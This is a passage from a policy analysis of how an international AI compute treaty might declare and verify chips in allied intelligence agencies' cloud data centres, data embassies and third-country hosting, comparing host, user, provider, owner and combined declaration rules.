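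A treaty could settle most of this in advance by having each party consent, on joining, to the release of a fixed list of facts. That would work between Britain, Australia and the United States if all three joined. If the United States stayed out, Australia would need a separate American promise before it could safely agree to declare anything of American origin.

### Company secrets and contract terms

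AWS has its own reasons for secrecy, because competitors would be interested in how it connects and cools its chips and in the mix of chip models it buys. Declaring a total in H100-equivalents would protect some of this information, since 4,000 H100-equivalents could be 4,000 H100s or a much smaller number of newer chips.

The contract may also stop a provider from talking about its customer. AWS told the Israeli business newspaper Globes, for its story *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code*, that it does not discuss customer relationships without the customer's consent. A law can override a promise of confidentiality, but without a legal order, a provider would probably say nothing about GCHQ unless GCHQ agreed.

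Project Nimbus, Israel's $1.2 billion contract with Google and Amazon, reportedly goes further by requiring coded payments that warn Israel of secret foreign court orders. *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a +972 Magazine report republished by The Wire, describes the code using leaked documents from Israel's Finance Ministry. Within 24 hours of handing over Israeli data, the company must pay Israel a sum based on the dialling code of the country that received it. The payment is 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39). If the order forbids even that hint, the company must pay 100,000 shekels. Israeli officials noted that their demands "might collide" with American law.

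Google called the accusations false and told Android Authority that "an RFP does not reflect a final contract" (*Google calls allegations of 'secret code' in international cloud services deal 'absurd'*, 2025). An RFP, or request for proposals, tells bidders what a buyer wants. However, The Wire reported that the leaked papers included a finalised version of the contract. Amazon said it had no processes for circumventing its confidentiality obligations under binding orders, which is narrower than denying that the clause exists. Neither company answered when asked whether it had used the code. The Finance Ministry said the suggestion that it makes companies break the law was baseless and that the agreements were confidential.

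Nimbus also reportedly sets heavy financial penalties for cutting off service. Microsoft faced no such clause when it acted against Unit 8200, because it had a standard commercial relationship with the Israeli defence ministry under its usual terms of use, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*.

Nothing public suggests that the British or Australian contracts provide for a secret warning to the agency. Such a warning would matter little for an ordinary declaration, since the agency would know what its own government was declaring. It would matter if the United States quietly asked AWS for delivery records to check an ally's figures, because the agency would have time to make its records match.

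Contracts can also govern where the work runs. Globes reported that Nimbus keeps its data on servers in Israel but that most of the AI activity still took place abroad. If so, Israel would need the companies' records to determine which country hosted a job.

### Managed access to secret sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for checking a secret site without exposing everything in it. A party that suspects a breach can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, including at undeclared sites. The inspected state must admit the inspectors but can negotiate what they see, under what the convention calls managed access.

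*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the rules. The accused state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether particular substances are present. It may let the inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of opening every one. No inspector may be a national of the accusing or the accused state, so in a dispute between China and Britain, neither Chinese nor British inspectors could enter GCHQ's data centre.

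In return, the state must allow as much access as it can and may not use national security to hide a breach. It must also make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that whatever it covered does not breach the treaty, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. If it stops staff from answering questions, the inspectors can record the refusal in their report, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Rules of Verification*.

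Random selection would also work well in server halls. Suppose a hall has 500 cabinets, 25 of which contain undeclared chips. If inspectors opened 50 cabinets at random, they would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one of the 25. They would need to see only the chips, not the screens or the data.

Logging off the computers would work badly in AI inspections, because the logs on them are the main evidence of a training run. The timetable is also too slow, since the state can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them into the site. Meanwhile the inspectors can watch the exits and check vehicles, but they may not inspect people leaving the site. An engineer could spend days deleting the logs and walk out with a checkpoint on a disk.

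Managed access also has less of a track record than its long text suggests. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) considers a challenge inspection after the 2018 chemical attack on Douma and describes the procedure as "uncharted territory", because no party had ever requested such an inspection. Britain ran trial inspections at some of its own military sites during the negotiations, but it wanted the method to succeed, so the trials are weak evidence of how a suspected cheat would behave.

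### Totals and sealed figures

An agency could protect more of its work by declaring totals instead of details. Australia could report the total H100-equivalents across its classified clouds without saying how many are in each building. The United States could compare that total with AWS's deliveries, but the comparison would miss chips that reached Australia through other suppliers.

Inspectors could use electricity readings to check on training without learning anything about the data. Suppose 1,000 H100s and their cooling draw 1 megawatt when busy and a quarter of that when idle. Over a 30-day month, they would use 180 megawatt-hours if always idle and 720 if always busy. A reading of 234 would be consistent with three days of full work, enough for at most about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP at the H100's rated speed. The agency could not have completed a run of 10²⁴ FLOP that month. Four such months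 would be just enough for one, so inspectors would have to add up the readings over several months.

This works only for a lightly used cloud. If 4,300 H100s translated recordings around the clock, they could perform up to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, 11 times the limit in the proposed ban, and inspectors could not tell from the meter whether the chips were translating or training. Frequent readings would also be risky for the agency, because a jump in one week might reveal a military operation. Monthly or quarterly totals would hide most such jumps, and inspectors could compare the totals with the electricity supplier's bills.

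A state could put details it can't publish into a sealed record. The agency would run its log and a secret random number through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code, and give only the code to the treaty body. Nobody could work back from the code to the log, but if the agency later had to open the log, the body could repeat the calculation to check whether anyone had altered it. Without the random number, an outsider could guess short entries, such as serial numbers, and test each guess against the code.

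Sealing would suit the serial numbers and the model. Inspectors could pick 50 sealed serial numbers at random and ask Australia to unseal them and produce the chips. If ASD sealed the checkpoint at the end of its training and GCHQ sealed the one it started from, using the same random number, matching codes would show that the two agencies had split one run. Neither would have to reveal the model to outsiders. But a seal proves only that a record has not changed since the agency sealed it, so it would not expose a log that was false from the start.

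Inspectors would need something to compare a sealed log with to test whether it was true. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a small computing cluster, guarded by both sides, that would repeat parts of a declared job and check that the results match. Meters would then show whether the declared jobs account for all the computing the site could have done. The method is designed to keep models and data confidential, so inspectors might learn only whether a job passed. It still has unsolved technical problems. The study also concentrates on thousands of chips running for months, so a cloud with a few hundred chips might be too small for the method. GCHQ would also have to copy classified data onto a cluster that foreigners helped to guard.

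Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but the study rates their effectiveness as unclear because it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview a site's staff in the presence of government representatives. But under Australia's secrecy laws, an AWS engineer in Canberra would need ASD's authorisation to tell an inspector that the agency had trained a model there.

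## Which rule would cover these clouds without gaps or double counting?

An AWS engineer in Canberra may need ASD's permission to talk to an inspector, but some government still has to sign the declaration. A treaty could choose that government in five ways:

- Under a host rule, the state where the data centre stands declares it.
- Under a user rule, the state whose agencies run the work declares it.
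- Under a provider rule, the cloud company's home state declares it.
- Under an owner rule, the state of whoever owns the hardware declares it.
- Under an every-state rule, each state with jurisdiction or control declares it.

Suppose the British cloud holds 1,000 H100-equivalents and the Australian one 1,500. These numbers are hypothetical because neither government has published a count. A rule with no gaps and no double counting would put exactly 2,500 in the treaty's records. The table shows what each government would report if Britain, Australia and the United States all joined the treaty, and the total if only the United States and China did.

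| Rule | Britain | Australia | United States | Total, all three joined | Total, only US and China joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 1,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| User | 1,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Provider | 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Owner, if AWS owns the machines | 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Owner, if the agencies own them | 1,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Every state | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2,500 |

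### Why the totals differ

The host and user rules give the same figures because Britain and Australia each host their own agencies' work. The United States reports none of the 2,500 chips, although an American company supplies both clouds. If the treaty's only purpose is to count the world's AI computing, this omission does no harm, because Britain and Australia report every chip.

The user rule gets harder to apply when allies share a cloud. If American analysts used the Canberra servers a tenth of the time, the two governments could divide the 1,500 chips by hours of use, with 1,350 for Australia and 150 for the United States. They would need ASD's usage records to do this. Without an agreed split, Australia would probably report all 1,500 and the United States another 150, for a total of 1,650.

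Under the provider rule, the United States reports all 2,500, including machines its officials have no right to see. The rule does not cover computing that no cloud company supplies, so if GCHQ bought 400 more H100s and ran them itself, nobody would declare them. If Britain and Australia joined the treaty and the United States did not, nothing would be reported under this rule.

Under the owner rule, which country declares the machines depends on contracts that nobody has published. If AWS's Australian subsidiary owns them, negotiators would also have to decide whether a company's nationality follows its place of registration (Australia) or its parent (the United States). Ownership is also easy to change without moving the machines. AWS could sell them to an Irish leasing firm and rent them back, and Ireland would become the declarer.

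The every-state rule covers the most facilities, because a facility escapes only if none of the states linked to it has joined the treaty. But it counts 2,500 chips as 5,000. This double counting would matter most if the treaty limited each government's computing, because 2,500 chips that American agencies cannot use would count against the American limit.

Estimates by Richardson and colleagues imply that American companies run roughly 22% of the world's computing capacity at sites abroad. If host states and home states both reported this capacity, it would be counted twice, and the reports would add up to about 122% of the real total. Chinese companies' data centres abroad would push the reported total higher.

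All this assumes that "jurisdiction" includes authority over a company working abroad. If the word covers only places, as it does for ordinary plants in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States has nothing to report and the every-state rule gives the same 2,500 as the host rule. So negotiators could agree on the phrase "jurisdiction or control" and later find that their totals differed by a factor of two.

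### An ally's agency on servers in the United States

Suppose ASD rents 500 H100-equivalents in Virginia when its own cloud is busy. Nobody has reported such an arrangement. The United States would declare the chips under the host, provider and owner rules, and Australia would declare them under the user rule. Under the every-state rule, both countries would declare them, so the 500 chips would be counted as 1,000.

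The host rule works well here, since the United States has full authority over the building and the company, but it doesn't show whose work the chips are doing. If a treaty limited chips by territory alone, Australia could stay within its own limit at home and rent thousands more in Virginia, where they would count as American. The United States would notice that it had less of its quota left and might object, or it might be glad to let an ally use some of it.

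A user rule would cover the rental, but only if it measured computing instead of counting chips. Suppose ASD rented 5,000 H100s for ten days in a 90-day reporting period, an average of about 560 chips over the period. Running at 40% of their rated speed, the 5,000 chips would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in those ten days, which is above the level at which Scher and colleagues propose a ban. If the treaty required Australia to report only the number of chips in use on the last day of the quarter, it could truthfully report zero.

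### Servers in a third country

When a Dutch ministry uses 5,000 of Amazon's H100-equivalents in Aragón, the results of the five rules differ more. Spain declares them under the host rule, the Netherlands under the user rule, and the United States under the provider rule. The United States is also the one to declare them under the owner rule if Amazon still owns the machines. Under the every-state rule, all three countries declare them, so the reported total is 15,000.

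The host rule can also fail when a host doesn't know who its tenants are, as it might have with Unit 8200's recordings in the Netherlands. The host could still count machines, so its declaration would be accurate about hardware but would not cover how it was used. The user rule would have relied on Israel to volunteer the information.

### Data embassies

Some governments have negotiated legal protection for data embassies, which are computing sites that one state keeps in another. Estonia signed the best-known agreement of this kind with Luxembourg in June 2017. Monaco opened its own data embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to Luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

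The Estonian agreement is short, and its full text is in Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill the Luxembourg government sent to parliament for approval. Luxembourg leases Estonia a dedicated space, which is in a data centre owned by the Luxembourg government, according to OECD OPSI, an observatory of public-sector innovation. Luxembourg's police, judges and other officials may not enter without the approval of Estonia's representative, although the agreement presumes approval in a fire or similar emergency. Estonia owns the equipment, which is immune from every form of legal process, and everything stored on it counts as Estonian state archives.

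According to Luxembourg's explanatory note to the bill, the site is not legally an embassy despite its name, and the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations doesn't apply to it. The agreement doesn't give people immunity either, so a technician who committed a crime there could be tried in a Luxembourg court.

Under a host rule, Luxembourg would have to declare the contents of a room that its officials can't enter without Estonia's permission. As landlord, it knows the address and the floor space, and it probably sees the electricity bill. The definition of "equipment" also appears to require the two governments' IT authorities to agree on what Estonia installs. Luxembourg could pass that list on, but it would need Estonia's permission to check it. Under the user and owner rules, the declaration would come from Estonia, which can enter the room and count the equipment.

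Article 7 of the agreement would help enforce a computing treaty, because it forbids any use of the premises that is incompatible with the agreement's purpose or with other rules of international law. If Estonia had joined a treaty against large training runs and carried one out in Luxembourg, it would have broken both agreements. But a modest cluster could finish a forbidden run in about a month, and the remedies are slower. The two governments would go to arbitration, where choosing the arbitrators alone could take three months or more. Either side can end the agreement, but only with 24 months' notice.

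No American company is part of the Estonian arrangement, and the protection would be weaker if one were. The agreement defines the protected equipment as assets that Estonia owns, so machines rented from Amazon would need a new clause. Luxembourg's promise also binds only Luxembourg, so an American court could still order Amazon to hand over any records it had about a customer there.

Saudi Arabia has drafted a law that would let foreign governments and companies use their own legal systems there. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes three kinds of hub. A private hub hosts data for the sole use of a "guest country" and operates entirely under that country's law. In an extended hub, a private operator serves its own subscribers, also under the guest country's law. In a virtual hub, a Saudi-based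 provider follows the law of the foreign state where its customer is domiciled or incorporated.

The extended hub most closely resembles an American cloud in a third country. If the United States were the guest country and AWS the operator, American law would govern AWS's services in Riyadh, even for a customer from a third state. For private hubs, the draft also makes the guest country responsible for complying with international legal requirements, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*, which is close to a user rule. The draft wouldn't release Saudi Arabia from a treaty that put the duty on hosts, because a state can't use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty, but Saudi Arabia might be reluctant to sign one.

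These cases are still rare. *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat 'digital bullseye' risk* (Davison, 2026) reports that, according to the research firm Gartner, only a few nations have formal data embassies. Gartner forecasts that at least 15% of nations in volatile regions will have agreements for one by 2029, though it sells advice to the buyers of such services, so the forecast deserves some caution. A treaty drafted now would still need to address these cases.

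| Rule | ASD renting servers in Virginia | Dutch ministry on Amazon servers in Spain | Estonian data embassy in Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | United States | Spain | Luxembourg, which can't enter |
| User | Australia | Netherlands | Estonia |
| Provider | United States | United States | Luxembourg, if a government landlord counts as a provider |
| Owner | United States | United States | Estonia |
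| Every state | United States and Australia | All three | Luxembourg and Estonia |

### An agreement between only the United States and China

Under a treaty with only two members, the host rule would leave all 2,500 chips undeclared. Britain and Australia would be outside the treaty and owe no declaration, and the United States would have none of their chips on its soil to report. The user rule would fail for the same reason, unless American personnel used the allied servers.

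By early December 2026, Washington and Beijing had nothing like such a treaty. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, they agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (People's Daily Online, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026, item 7). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

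The plans for November were a little more specific. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a copy of the same story on ChinaTechNews.com, adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

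Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua reported that Xi asked for more coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control (republished in Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

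None of these accounts contains a promise to count chips, report training runs or admit inspectors. The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where trade was expected to take up much of the agenda. An incident channel is also a poor start for routine declarations, because governments use it after something has gone wrong.

The allies have no seat in the US-China talks on AI. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, from the Brookings think tank, lists wider international cooperation and the talks' relationship to chip export controls among the issues the two countries still have to address. It also says that the United States sent technical experts to a 2024 meeting in Geneva, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Negotiators would have to fix that mismatch before they could discuss what counts as one data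 centre.

Scher and colleagues want Washington and Beijing to lead, but they expect the next closest developer to undermine a bilateral halt without global enforcement, probably within a couple of years. They think an alliance of the two powers could bring in nearly all other states through incentives such as security and access to AI infrastructure, or through sanctions if those failed. The host rule would work again once Britain and Australia joined, but a bilateral deal would need another rule for the years before that.

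The provider rule fills the gap, because the United States reports AWS's chips wherever they are. It would also require the United States to report far more foreign computing than China, even if some Chinese projects are missing from the sample of Richardson and colleagues. In that sample, American operators accounted for roughly ten times as much investment as Chinese ones, even counting data centres inside China.

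### A combined rule

The host rule has the best declarer in most cases, and the every-state rule has the best coverage. A treaty could combine them by collecting reports from every state involved while letting only one of them add to the total. No government has proposed the rule below. It is original analysis, put together from the precedents for chemical plants, shared missiles and joint satellite launches:

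1. The host state is the lead declarer for each facility on its territory. The states involved can jointly notify the treaty body that another of them will take over. If the host has not joined the treaty, the duty passes to the user state, and if that state has not joined either, to the provider's home state.
2. Every other party with a link to the facility must assist, by supplying the facts it has or can lawfully obtain.
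3. The treaty body gives each facility one identifier. Every report about the facility carries it, and the body adds up chips by identifier, not by report.
4. No party may use another state's territory or agencies to exceed its own limits, or let its companies do so.

Australia would declare 1,500 chips for its cloud under an identifier such as AU-07. The United States would require AWS to list the chips it had delivered, and would file that list under the same identifier. Because the identifiers match, the treaty body would count the chips once, recording 1,500 rather than 3,000. If the American list showed 1,700, the body would ask both governments about the extra 200, which might be broken, in storage or at an undeclared site.

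The identifier works only if everyone agrees on what one facility is. Otherwise the three reported Australian data centres might be counted separately, and each might fall below a threshold. Sites that one operator runs on a shared network should have a single identifier, as they do under the American export rule of November 2026. Serial numbers would help catch double counting, since a chip listed under two identifiers would stand out immediately.

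The table applies the rule to each situation. The last row has the same 2,500 chips, but Britain and Australia are outside the treaty.

| Situation | Lead declarer | Must assist | Chips counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| British cloud | Britain | United States | 1,000 |
| Australian cloud | Australia | United States | 1,500 |
| ASD renting in Virginia | United States | Australia | 500 |
| Dutch ministry in Aragón | Spain | Netherlands and United States | 5,000 |
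| Estonian data embassy | Estonia, if both states give notice; otherwise Luxembourg | The other state | All the chips on site |
| US-China agreement | United States | Nobody | 2,500 |

Estonia and Luxembourg would have good reason to give notice, because Luxembourg would otherwise have to vouch for machines it couldn't inspect. If they forgot, the facility would still be covered, because Luxembourg would be responsible for it.

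The combined rule counts machines, so it would still miss a training run that ASD and GCHQ split between them. A limit on training would need a second identifier that followed the model from site to site, and the agencies would have to attach it themselves.

### What Washington would say

None of the three governments has commented on a rule like this, so the objections below are inferences from their interests and past conduct.

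American officials would probably complain first that they would have to answer for work they cannot see. That complaint is easy to meet when Britain and Australia are parties, because the United States then only assists. It reports what AWS delivered, not what ASD does with the machines. If Australian secrecy law blocked part of AWS's list, Australia would have to explain the refusal.

The complaint is much stronger in a US-China agreement, because Washington becomes the lead declarer for sites in other countries. Its declaration should then cover only deliveries, with a date and a note that the figures come from company records. If ASD later moved 300 chips to another building, the American report would be out of date but not false. The United States should not promise China that nobody in Canberra was training a forbidden model. At most, it could pass on Australia's written assurance of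 this.

The volume of reporting would also bother Washington, because with only two parties to the treaty, the rule would make the United States declare almost every large American-run data centre outside the two countries. Negotiators could limit the fallback to clouds that companies run for foreign governments. That would make the list much shorter, but a government could then keep its cloud off the list by renting through a private contractor.

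Another worry is commercial, and it seems to me harder to dismiss. If buying from AWS meant that China received a report, an ally might prefer a French provider next time. GCHQ found no British company with the necessary scale, so the threat isn't immediate. Still, an American official could fairly argue that the rule would penalise American companies for a duty their competitors' governments had not accepted.

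### What London and Canberra would say

Britain and Australia would object that a treaty was exposing their intelligence work. The declaration in the combined rule covers hardware and location and needn't cover the work itself, but a rival can still learn something from a chip count. If Australia's count rose from 1,500 to 6,000 in a year, Chinese analysts would conclude that ASD had begun something new.

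Reporting in bands would hide exact chip counts but make the reports less accurate. With bands 1,000 wide, Australia would report "1,000 to 1,999" and could add 499 chips without changing bands. If the British cloud's 1,000 chips were reported in the same band, the combined total could be anywhere from 2,000 to 3,998, and inspectors could no longer use the reports to find 200 missing chips. If the two governments trusted the treaty body with the exact figures, it could keep them confidential and publish only the bands.

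Britain and Australia might stay out of the treaty. If the United States joined, their clouds would still have to be declared, because the duty would pass to Washington. The rule that an ally must consent before its secrets are shared further would offer limited help, since the delivery figures would come from AWS and not from British or Australian intelligence. London would no doubt dislike having to choose between joining to write the declaration itself and leaving it to the Americans, and would press Washington not to sign a treaty that forced that choice.

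A blanket exemption for intelligence agencies, the obvious compromise, would reopen the gap. If only Britain obtained one, the records would include only 1,500 of the 2,500 chips. If both countries did, the treaty would cover neither cloud.

### What Beijing would say

China could see the allied clouds as a loophole because American companies supply them and they work closely with American agencies, but their computing doesn't count as American. How much this should worry China depends on the treaty's limit on the size of a run. At 40% of their rated speed, 2,500 H100s working together would need about 12 days for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which Scher and colleagues propose a ban. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them more than three years. If that were the limit, clouds of this size would pose little threat, and China's main concern would be their growth.

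The non-circumvention promise could cover growth by treating the existing chips as a fixed allowance. If the treaty recorded 2,500 chips for the two clouds and AWS then delivered another 5,000 to Canberra, those 5,000 would count against the American limit until Australia joined and accepted its own limit. Washington would then have a reason to hold AWS back or persuade Canberra to sign. Australia might resent having its intelligence budget tied to an American quota.

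China would also want to check compliance, but it mostly couldn't. Satellites would not reliably find clouds this small, and inspectors would have no right to enter a site in a country outside the treaty. China would have only American delivery figures and whatever its own spies could learn.

The same clause would bind China. Richardson and colleagues found Chinese operators in countries such as Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh, and China would have to report the chips its companies supplied to governments there. Its officials might decide that the allied clouds were too small to justify that disclosure, and instead ask for a recorded right to leave the treaty if the allowance was exceeded. The Soviet Union took roughly this position over British missiles, but without a numerical limit.
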